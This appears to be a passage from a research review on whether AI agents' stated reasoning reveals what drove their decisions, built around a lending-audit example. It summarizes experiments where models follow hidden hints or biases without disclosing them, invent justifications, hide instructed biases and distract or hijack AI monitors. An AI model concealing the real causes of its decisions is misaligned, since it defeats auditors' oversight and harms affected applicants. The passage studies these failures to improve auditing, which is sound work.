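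0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

Information here is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the reasoning carries 0.005 nats about Y beyond what is in the prompt, it can raise a monitor's accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The formula gives only an upper limit, so an actual monitor may gain less.

Anwar and colleagues also show that reasoning can be closely tied to the output and still be useless for detecting a particular problem. They split the information that the reasoning carries about the output into two parts:

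I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The first part is about the attribute of interest, and the second is about the rest of the output. For example, the loan agent's reasoning might let a reader predict which figures the refusal letter will quote, but not whether the letter will name the credit bureau, as US law requires. So information about the output is necessary for uplift but not sufficient.

This model fits live monitoring better than an audit after the event. It assumes that Y depends only on the prompt and the output, and an auditor usually has both. An ideal reader with both would learn nothing more about Y from the reasoning, although the reasoning might help a real auditor find the problem sooner. The cause of a refusal isn't a property of the prompt and the refusal alone, so the equation for R and T covers it but the uplift formula doesn't.

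### Why more text doesn't always help

Real readers fall short of the ideal, which Anwar and colleagues attribute to two kinds of error. The information gap arises when a monitor reads the agent's reasoning but misjudges what the agent will do. An auditor who misunderstood an abbreviation in the loan agent's notes would have this problem. Elicitation error arises when a monitor can't recognize the attribute even after seeing the output. For instance, an auditor might have both credit reports on screen and not notice that the dates of birth differ.

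The monitor's loss in accuracy is at most √(2ε), where ε is the average mismatch between its predictions and those of the ideal monitor. This mismatch is no larger than the sum of the information gap and the elicitation error. Using the agent's own model as the monitor removes the information gap, because its predictions of what the agent will do are correct by construction. It doesn't remove elicitation error, which Anwar and colleagues expect to be the larger problem with current models. They point to cases in which misleading rationalizations distracted AI monitors and others in which planted instructions hijacked them. So although extra text can't make an ideal monitor less accurate, it can do so to a real one.

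The equation also requires a transcript that contains the rationale. If a developer has kept only the tool calls, the rationale may hold information that the stored record lacks. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a database failure. In one run, the agent checks the listener, the program that accepts connections, because it is working through the system layer by layer. In another, it makes the same check because it has noticed the letters "TNS" in an error message. The tool calls are identical, so they can't show why the agent checked the listener. A note from the agent might, although the note would need checking too. A developer who has to save space therefore can't assume that the tool calls make the agent's notes redundant.

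An explanation that the auditor requests later isn't part of T either. If the auditor gives the model only the stored transcript, the new explanation depends on the original run only through that transcript. It may help a busy auditor find the right page, but an ideal reader would learn nothing new about the run from it.

### The case for auditing rationales anyway

Some arguments for auditing rationales don't depend on faithfulness. Put together, they run as follows:

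1. To hold an actor accountable is to judge the account it gives of its conduct.
2. Doctors' case notes and judges' opinions are also self-reported, and people find them useful for audit.
3. People misreport their reasons too, so the fact that agents do so can't disqualify their accounts.
4. Auditors should therefore accept an agent's rationale as evidence, even if nobody has shown it to be faithful.

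Nguyen and colleagues defend the claim about accountability. They treat the agent as a stand-in for an accountable actor and its rationale as testimony that reveals the model's priorities. Their experiment gives this some support. Human coders read about 20 sampled responses per condition and found that the LLaMA version trained on inverted norms cited self-interest 85% of the time, while the original model mostly cited safety rules or moral principles. The rationales therefore carried information about the training, regardless of what caused any single answer. But when the researchers added an instruction to follow norms of honesty and fairness, every sampled response from every version cited moral principles, so an auditor reading those rationales would have seen no sign of the difference in training.

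Nguyen and colleagues take their idea of accountability from public administration. The original definition, in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or an audit office. The actor has to give reasons for what it did and defend them before the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor must also supply data on its tasks, outcomes or procedures, and the forum can challenge whether that information is adequate. A definition by Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, also includes establishing facts and assigning causality. Under either definition, judging the rationale is only part of an auditor's job.

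A defender can reply that the lender is the accountable actor. If the lender adopts the agent's rationale as its own reason for refusing someone, it must answer for that reason, and the auditor has a specific claim to test. This is a good argument for requiring and keeping rationales, but it doesn't make them evidence of what caused the refusal.

### Case notes and judicial opinions

Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, accept that an agent may rationalize, or fill its notes with plausible but empty statements. They argue that self-reported reasoning is still much more useful than none, and that medical case notes and legal opinions are foundational for audit even though they are self-reported too.

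Case notes are a less reassuring precedent than this suggests. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient encounters. Their observations corroborated only 38.5% of the groups of symptoms the doctors documented reviewing and 53.2% of the body systems they documented examining. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of 49 video-recorded visits at US Veterans Affairs clinics, found that nearly half of the notes contained information reviewers couldn't verify, and that most of the issues patients raised were missing from the notes. The notes still scored above 4 out of 5 on every quality item assessed except thoroughness. These are failures of report accuracy, and they suggest that a note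 can score well on quality without being a reliable record of the visit.

Judicial opinions raise the question of faithfulness more directly. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide a realistic appeal, and varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges affirmed the conviction differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics, so an auditor who relied on those reasons would have identified the wrong cause.

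That result may not apply to judges in general. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) reports a preregistered experiment in which 61 federal judges decided a car accident case. The experiment found no effect of legally irrelevant sympathies on the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law itself affected them.

Stated reasons can be valuable even if they don't describe what caused a decision. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, note that written reasons also constrain judges' discretion, and that writing them is expected to encourage more careful thought. Writing reasons before deciding might similarly improve an agent's future decisions, but an auditor examining a past refusal would still not know what caused it.

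Vispute and Kadam propose a more practical approach: checking the self-report by wrapping an agent's tools in software that records every call in a log the agent can't alter, then comparing that log with the agent's own notes. This would catch an agent that reported searching one region while its tool call named another. An auditor could also measure how often agents act on a particular intention after stating it. As Vispute and Kadam acknowledge, the comparison verifies the agent's actions but not its reasons. It still gives agents' notes some of the outside checking that makes case notes usable.

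### People misreport their reasons too

The comparison with human self-report usually starts with *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study it describes, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them named position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost all denied that it had mattered.

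Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by consulting general theories about what would plausibly cause them. On this account, a report is correct when the true cause is also a plausible one. If agents' rationales work similarly, they will be most accurate about ordinary causes, such as a high debt ratio, and least accurate about causes that seem irrelevant or improper, which are often the ones an auditor most needs to find.

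Later work found people's accounts of their own choices to be more accurate. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked participants how much weight they had given to each feature of the options before them. Across the studies, the average correlation between the reported weights and those the researchers inferred from the choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86. Between a third and a half of participants described their overall method of choosing fully correctly, two to three times as many as chance would predict. A philosophical paper, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the stocking study tested whether people know the causes of their decisions, which is different from being able to observe themselves deciding. The distinction matters for theories of introspection, but an auditor needs to know what caused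 an applicant to be refused.

So people's reports of their reasons are useful but need checking, and it would be odd to hold agents to a stricter standard without a reason. Barez and colleagues give three reasons for doing so. First, in critical fields, others can cross-examine a person's account against documents and other direct evidence, but people often use a model's reasoning without any such check. Second, training can teach a model to pursue an aim without writing it down, while people aren't normally trained to keep their real thoughts separate from what they say. Third, law and morality restrict the inspection of human minds but not of a model's internal activity.

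An auditor can answer the first of these reasons by doing the cross-examination. People have an incentive to hide their reasons more often than the second suggests, as the commerce secretary apparently did in the census case. The third is right in principle, but few outside auditors have access to a commercial model's internals, and Barez and colleagues concede that the most detailed inspection methods scale poorly.

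Auditors can also repeat a test more reliably on an agent than on a person, without examining the model's internals. A loan officer who receives the same file fifty times, with only the postcode changed, will soon notice and may start to answer differently. A lender can run its agent on each version in a separate session, so that it has no memory of the others, and count the refusals.

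## Experiments with a known hidden influence

If a lender reruns its agent with only the postcode changed and the decision flips, it can check whether the agent's reasoning mentions the postcode. Researchers have run experiments like this since 2023, usually planting the influence themselves so they know in advance what a faithful explanation must mention.

### How a hint test works

Most of these experiments use multiple-choice questions and a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed four steps:

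1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer. One hint says that a Stanford professor believes the answer is, for example, C.
3. If the model switches from another answer to C, Young treats the hint as the cause and keeps the case.
4. A judge, usually another AI model, reads the reasoning text in those cases and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

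The share of cases that pass the last step is the admission rate. Researchers often call it a faithfulness rate, but it measures less than faithfulness, because a text can include this admission and still misdescribe everything else. The third step is also imperfect, because Young ran each version only once. The settings reduced random variation, but a few of the switches may still have had nothing to do with the hint.

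Two earlier studies shaped this method. Barez and colleagues report that Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which write long reasoning text before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and a later experiment found a much higher rate for DeepSeek-R1.

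### Admission rates depend on the hint and the judge

That later experiment was Young's. It covered 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 498 questions from two academic benchmarks. The five hints that consisted of added text changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. (A sixth hint only reordered the options, which left no text for a judge to look for.)

Two judges assessed each case. One, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the model's answer depended on the hint. The other was a two-stage pipeline. It accepted any text containing a set phrase, such as "the professor suggested", and passed the rest to a panel of three other models.

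| Hint | What the prompt claimed | Cases | Admitted, according to Sonnet | Admitted, according to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
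| Grader hacking | The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical information | Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Sonnet's count, models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, 89.9%. Model size was a poor predictor of the rate, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

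Models were least likely to acknowledge social pressure, meaning deference to an expert or to their own earlier answer. They more often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules. Young suggests that training teaches models to flag ethical violations but also to present themselves as independent reasoners, though the experiment didn't test this. The rate could also vary widely between hints for the same model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grader hint 96.4% of the time and the professor's opinion only 24.2% of the time, so its overall rate of 68.3% would badly mislead an auditor about both.

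All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which may make them easier to notice. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern holds more widely, an agent will be least likely to disclose an improper factor when it leads to a decision that looks correct. A postcode is less conspicuous than any of these hints because it doesn't specify a decision.

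The choice of judge mattered almost as much as the choice of hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases. The phrase search alone gave an admission rate of 74.4%, the full pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. The pipeline and Sonnet disagreed most about the professor hint. In 883 cases only the pipeline found an admission, and in two cases only Sonnet did. The pipeline accepted any matching mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet counted a mention only if the answer rested on the professor's opinion. The choice of judge also changed the ranking of models, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the pipeline and seventh by Sonnet.

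DeepSeek-R1 therefore has three published rates: 94.8% as judged by the pipeline, 74.8% as judged by Sonnet, and 39% from Chen and colleagues. The choice of judge accounts for only part of the spread, because Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's and the model may have changed between the two experiments. Young didn't check either judge against human labels, so it's unclear which is more accurate.

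An auditor could reasonably use both standards for different purposes. The looser standard treats any mention of a forbidden factor as a lead to follow, and these models did well by it with the professor hint. The auditor needs the stricter standard to report that the agent admitted relying on the factor, and the same texts meet it only about half the time.

### What the reasoning admits and the answer leaves out

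These rates come from the raw reasoning text, which most outside auditors of commercial agents never see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used nearly the same cases, 10,506 in all, to compare that text with the final answer, searching both for keywords connected with each hint.

| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text and final answer | 32.4% |
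| Reasoning text only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Models mentioned the hint in 33% of their answers and 88% of their reasoning texts. An answer almost never mentioned the hint when the reasoning text did not. Models also differed greatly. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B usually mentioned it in both.

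The 55.4% figure includes answers that gave no reasons at all, so it is not the share of written rationales that hide their real cause. Young read more than 60 of the cases closely and found that the most common pattern among models that omitted hints was to answer with a single letter. The prompt had asked the models to select one answer, not to justify it.

Two rarer patterns are closer to a misleading rationale. In one, the model used a euphemism, such as "the given information" when the prompt had described unauthorized access to an answer key. In the other, the model invented a justification. On a question about diabetic patients with catheters, DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning text that high blood sugar encourages bacterial growth, which supported option B. In its answer, it defended the hinted option D, arguing that diabetics produce more dilute urine and so fewer mineral deposits.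 That argument appeared nowhere in the reasoning text. An auditor who saw only the answer would have had a plausible medical explanation and no reason to doubt it.

The keyword method is crude because it misses paraphrases and counts ordinary words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which are likely to appear by chance in reasoning thousands of words long. The gap between reasoning and answer may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table. About 6.5% of the outputs also hit a length limit, which could have cut off an admission, but Young estimates that this affects the totals by at most about three percentage points.

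Commercial models also often leave the hidden influence out of their explanations. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on medical questions with misleading hints, and they chose the hinted wrong answer 74%, 80% and 85% of the time, respectively. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of the cases where the hint was wrong, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

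A model's later explanation of its answer is no substitute for its reasoning text. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible reason in the reasoning text of three open models. When the models were then asked to explain their answers, their explanations disclosed the planted reason in 14.2% to 70.9% of cases.

### Influences that nobody planted

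A planted hint is an artificial test, and a model might respond to it differently than to the influences present in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. They wrote 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and the same question with the films swapped, and asked each question ten times. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

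Some models gave the same answer to both questions and justified it each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered, correctly, that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning that the two are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, in one case arguing that the comparison makes no sense for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might accept it.

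A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned toward yes or no on that whole group of questions, and its errors went in the same direction. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

These percentages look much better than the hint-test results, but the two tests measure different things. Hint tests measure how often a model fails to disclose something that influenced it. The paired questions measure the share of all pairs in which an undisclosed leaning produces a contradiction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% on the paired questions is therefore consistent with its disclosing only a quarter of hints in the hint tests.

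The question pairs also don't prove what caused the answers. Rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and in the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs had inconsistent facts but the same argument. In another 18%, the model changed only its argument, which faulty recall can't explain. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs remained ambiguous, so the very low rates may partly reflect flaws in the questions. They conclude that reasoning text is more useful for discounting a bad answer than for certifying a good one.

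A later study, also led by Arcuschin, came closer to an audit. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and the loan applications described earlier. They had a language model propose factors that might affect decisions, then varied one factor at a time. They reported a factor if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. On loans, five of the seven models favoured female applicants, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

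The researchers also tested whether their method could find a known bias. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain factors and, in half the tests, to keep this out of its reasoning. The method caught 85% of the biases the model was told to hide. However, if a model wrote that an applicant's background was irrelevant, the method counted the background as mentioned and could drop it from the list of hidden influences. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote such disclaimers. An auditor would still have to test whether the background affected the decision.

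### How far hint tests overstate the problem

One objection is that the tests are too easy, because a model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so its reasoning text may have little to do with the choice. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. It argued in an August 2025 post that reasoning text can be highly informative despite results like Chen's. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue.

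METR's result concerns influences that take work to use, so it doesn't contradict the hint tests. It supports Emmons and colleagues' argument about hard tasks. A lending bias takes no planning, so the hint tests are the better guide to what an agent will disclose about it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability*, object to the inference instead. Any explanation in words has to compress what happens inside a model, they argue, so a text that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. If so, the hint should sometimes appear when the model answers the same question again. They generated 128 answers to each question and kept the n answers that switched to the hinted option. If c of those admitted to the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen answers admits to it is:

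faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With a hint from a professor and k = 16, the figure came close to 90% for the small model Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. When the hint was a metadata tag or a visual marker, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three.

Even the 90% figure is compatible with answers that often omit the hint. If each answer had a 13% chance of disclosing the hint, at least one of 16 answers would disclose it about 90% of the time. An auditor with a single transcript would still miss the hint about seven times in eight.

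The estimate also depends on an unreliable judge. When Zaman and Srivastava compared its verdicts with their own, only 36% of the admissions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly reported an admission in 5% of texts would report at least one in 56% of sets of 16. But random errors should have raised the results for all three hints, so they probably don't explain the whole increase for the professor hint.

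Zaman and Srivastava also report that reasoning can carry part of a hint's effect without ever mentioning the hint, based on experiments that alter the reasoning text or the model. They conclude that leaving out the hint doesn't by itself prove the reasoning is unfaithful, though they don't claim that all reasoning text is faithful.

Part of this dispute is about what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to be complete, so they count any text that omits a decisive hint as unfaithful. They accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but consider any notable amount of it dangerous. The distinction makes little practical difference to an auditor looking for a forbidden factor, since a rationale that omits the postcode is equally unhelpful whether the omission is compression or rationalization. Zaman and Srivastava's experiment suggests that an auditor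 could usefully run the agent again on the same file several times and read every explanation for leads. If one of the new explanations mentioned a forbidden factor, that wouldn't prove the factor influenced the original run, but the auditor would know which factor to vary.

The blogger nostalgebraist defends stated reasoning more broadly in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. As Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues summarize the argument, other methods of explaining models have similar trouble with faithfulness and produce less expressive explanations. That is a good reason to keep reasoning text, but it doesn't make the text's failure to mention an influence any more informative.

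### What silence is worth

An auditor may learn little from a rationale that doesn't mention a forbidden factor. Suppose the postcode drives 10 of every 100 decisions, and the agent admits this a quarter of the time. On average, 2.5 of the 10 affected rationales mention the postcode and 7.5 don't. If none of the other 90 rationales mentions it, 97.5 rationales omit the postcode, and 7.5 of those belong to affected decisions. Reading a rationale that omits the postcode therefore lowers the probability that the postcode drove the decision from 10% to 7.7% (7.5 / 97.5).

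The result depends heavily on the admission rate. The table uses admission rates from the experiments above and still assumes that the factor drives 10% of decisions.

| Source of the admission rate | Admission rate | Probability after a silent text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 on religion in loan decisions (Arcuschin and colleagues) | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with hints (Chen and colleagues) | 25% | 7.7% |
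| Final answers of 12 open models, by keyword (Young) | 33% | 6.9% |
| Reasoning text of the same models, by Sonnet (Young) | 69.7% | 3.3% |
| Reasoning text of the same models, by keyword (Young) | 88% | 1.3% |

The two keyword rows give a rough idea of what the reasoning text adds. The probability falls from 10% to 6.9% when the final answer doesn't mention the influence, and to 1.3% when the reasoning text doesn't mention it. The 1.3% figure is probably too optimistic for a lender, because it comes from conspicuous hints and a generous search, and the table's only rate for a protected characteristic in loan decisions is also its lowest.

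An admission is much stronger evidence. In the first calculation it is conclusive, because no unaffected rationale mentions the postcode. In practice some will, for instance when an agent lists everything in the file. Let p be the share of decisions the factor drives, a the admission rate, and m the share of unaffected decisions whose rationale cites the factor anyway. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(driven | admission) = pa / [pa + (1 − p)m]

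P(driven | silence) = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − m)]

With p at 10%, a at 25% and m at 1%, an admission raises the probability from 10% to 74%, while silence lowers it only to 7.8%. If m is 5%, an admission raises it to only 36%. Young's tests can't be used to estimate m because they drop every case in which the model kept its original answer. Those cases are common. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models kept a correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of instances, and that many models often didn't mention the cue in those instances either.

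The absence of any admission is stronger evidence across a large batch of files than in a single file. If the postcode drove exactly 10 of 100 decisions and the agent admitted each one independently with a probability of 25%, the chance of finding no admission would be 0.75 to the power of 10, or about 6%. An auditor who read all 100 rationales and found none would therefore have fairly good evidence against an influence of that size. At an admission rate of 12.4%, the chance rises to 27%. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a model that hides a factor once may hide it every time. If the agent never mentions postcodes, reading more rationales gives the auditor no further evidence. To find out whether it ever does, the lender has to change the postcode, identify the decisions that flip, and read what the agent wrote about them.

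## Experiments that change the reasoning or look inside the model

Rerunning a loan application with a different postcode can show whether the postcode affected the decision, but not how the agent's written reasoning affected it. An agent that refused the loan may have reached that decision by working through the figures in writing, or it may have decided first and then written reasoning that supported the refusal. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by editing the reasoning partway through and letting the model continue, or by examining the model's internal activity as it writes. Outsiders can't edit reasoning that a provider withholds, so most of this evidence comes from open-weight models or from the developers.

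### Four ways to alter the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran four tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning was usually three to six sentences long.

- Truncation: cut the reasoning after a given sentence and ask for the answer at once. If the answer is the same, the missing sentences made no difference to it.
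- Inserted errors: replace one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model write the rest. If the answer changes, the model was probably using its reasoning.
- Paraphrase: reword the reasoning. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that a reader would miss.
- Filler: replace the reasoning with dots. If accuracy is still higher than with no reasoning, the model is doing useful work that it doesn't write down.

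The model relied heavily on its reasoning for some tasks and barely for others. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra word problems. Inserting errors into the reasoning produced almost the same ranking of tasks. On most tasks, larger, more capable models relied less on their reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues found little connection between how much a model relies on its reasoning and how much that reasoning improves its accuracy, so an auditor would learn little about reliance by comparing accuracy with and without reasoning. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model relied on it more for these questions than for any other set except algebra.

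Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so the original wording did not seem to contain useful hidden information. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no improvement over answering immediately. The result with dots was reassuring in 2023, but it no longer holds for some newer models.

### Models rely more on their reasoning when a task is hard

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, repeated the inserted-error test on a much larger scale. They started from questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

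The table shows how often three small open models followed the error, with their accuracy on the unedited questions in brackets.

| Model | School maths | Exam questions | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

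Gemma and Llama followed more errors on questions that were harder for them. DeepSeek's model, which was trained specifically for reasoning, followed fewer errors overall, and how often it did so was less closely related to its accuracy.

The comparison across columns is uneven because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the maths problems but inserted false statements elsewhere. They tested the missing combinations on Gemma. Difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. False statements in school maths led to a wrong answer 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in hard arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. Even among exam questions in the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

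The automatic labels exaggerated the effect on the hardest set, giving Gemma a rate of 44%, compared with 24% from two human annotators in a random sample. The annotators' rates were 15% for exam questions and zero for school maths, so the pattern held but was weaker. Early errors led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time and late ones 22.5%, partly because the model had less left to write after a late error.

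These results support Emmons and colleagues' argument that reasoning text is better evidence when the task requires written reasoning. If the lender's agent had to estimate income from a year of irregular bank deposits, the result would probably depend on what it wrote. Dividing 2,300 by 5,000 is so easy that the agent may arrive at 46% whatever it writes. Difficulty also depends on the model. If the lender switches to a more capable model, the reasoning may look the same but have less influence on the decision, so the lender would need to repeat the test.

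Jia and Mu stress that they measured only how the text influences the answer, so a model that ignores an edit may still have written an accurate account of its internal calculation. Text that influences the answer can also be incomplete. For example, the loan agent's reasoning doesn't fully explain its choice of report.

### What an edit can and can't show

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A second model inverted the first step, and the agent continued from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scored how similar the new answer was to the original. Khanzadeh counted a violation when the answer stayed nearly the same despite a substantial contradiction. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for maths. In one run, the agent had to start from the premise that people aren't changing the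 climate, but still gave almost exactly its original answer about global warming.

Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning was mostly theatre, but also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual answer. An agent that writes down why it rejects a false premise is using its reasoning, and an auditor could see this in the transcript. A high violation rate may therefore partly reflect good error correction.

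The figures are also hard to interpret. Khanzadeh describes a dataset of 500 questions but reports the overall rate of 76.7% for only 30 reasoning traces, too few to produce the three separate percentages. The tasks were questions with written answers, so the results may not apply to agents that act through tools.

It is difficult to tell automatically whether a model corrected an error in its reasoning or silently ignored it. Jia and Mu had an AI judge re-examine 15,336 cases in which the model had not followed the error. The judge classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of them as silently ignoring the error, depending on its instructions. Two people working from written definitions agreed on 97.4% of a separate sample, so an auditor would do better to have people check these labels.

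An edit to an agent's reasoning can also change a decision for reasons unrelated to the content it removes. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an agent that follows a group conversation and repeatedly decides whether to speak or stay silent. The agent ran on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba that can run with or without written reasoning. Cutting its reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The first result therefore may not mean that the missing half was important.

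The explanation is that the model speaks by default. Without reasoning, it chose to speak at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Disrupting the reasoning moved it back toward this default, and nearly all the decisions that changed went from silence to speech. Mendi and Bent therefore treat the 12.6-percentage-point difference between the two rates as the effect of the content that truncation left in place. This effect is modest but statistically reliable.

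A lender's agent could similarly tend to refuse applications whenever its reasoning is disrupted. Blanking out the reasoning on approved applications would then produce refusals regardless of what the reasoning contained. The same problem may affect one of the tests Zaman and Srivastava used to defend reasoning that omits a hint. They replaced all of the reasoning with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. Some answers may have changed because of the unusual format.

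Mendi and Bent also found that reasoning changed the agent's behaviour. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B interrupted at 23.2% of the moments that called for silence, down from 98.9%, but missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. If a lender's agent normally decides without written reasoning, an auditor who turns reasoning on to get an explanation will be examining a different decision process.

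### Which steps made a difference

An auditor with a long transcript also needs to know which lines deserve attention. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps without editing any of them. They cut the reasoning just before a step, let the model finish 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same with the cut just after the step. The importance of step t is the difference:

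importance(t) = P(original answer | text through step t) − P(original answer | text before step t)

In one geometry solution, the model stopped twice to check its work, using similar words each time. A general check of the problem setup did not change the probability of the original answer, but a check of one point's coordinates uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

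Such steps are rare. In maths solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, only 1.8% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 points. Du and colleagues had other language models try to find these steps from the text alone. The best model that had not been trained for this task scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

Training judges for this task helped, but mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. When the stronger trained judges picked the top 0.5% of steps in those solutions, 55% to 60% of their picks were consequential. In correct solutions, only 8% to 16% were. Some of this gap may exist because the model often produced a wrong answer abruptly in its last step, which gave the judges an easy clue. No people took part, so human auditors might do better or worse.

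Resampling finds turning points in uncertain decisions but misses consistent mistakes, a limitation that matters for audits. If the loan agent always picks the first report, all 50 continuations will pick it too, even when the cut comes before the choice. The choice would then have an importance of zero, although it determined the refusal. Du and colleagues make a similar point about logic problems, in which a step can be logically necessary but so predictable that resampling never removes it.

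Du and colleagues used the same method to study how a cue affects the reasoning that follows. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 personal stories whose writers had, by strong community consensus, been in the wrong. Adding a cue that the writer was not in the wrong raised the model's agreement with that view from 37% to 95% and lowered the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. With the cue present, the outcome was usually fixed before the reasoning began, and even steps that mentioned the cue seldom affected the outcome.

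### Tracing a calculation inside the model

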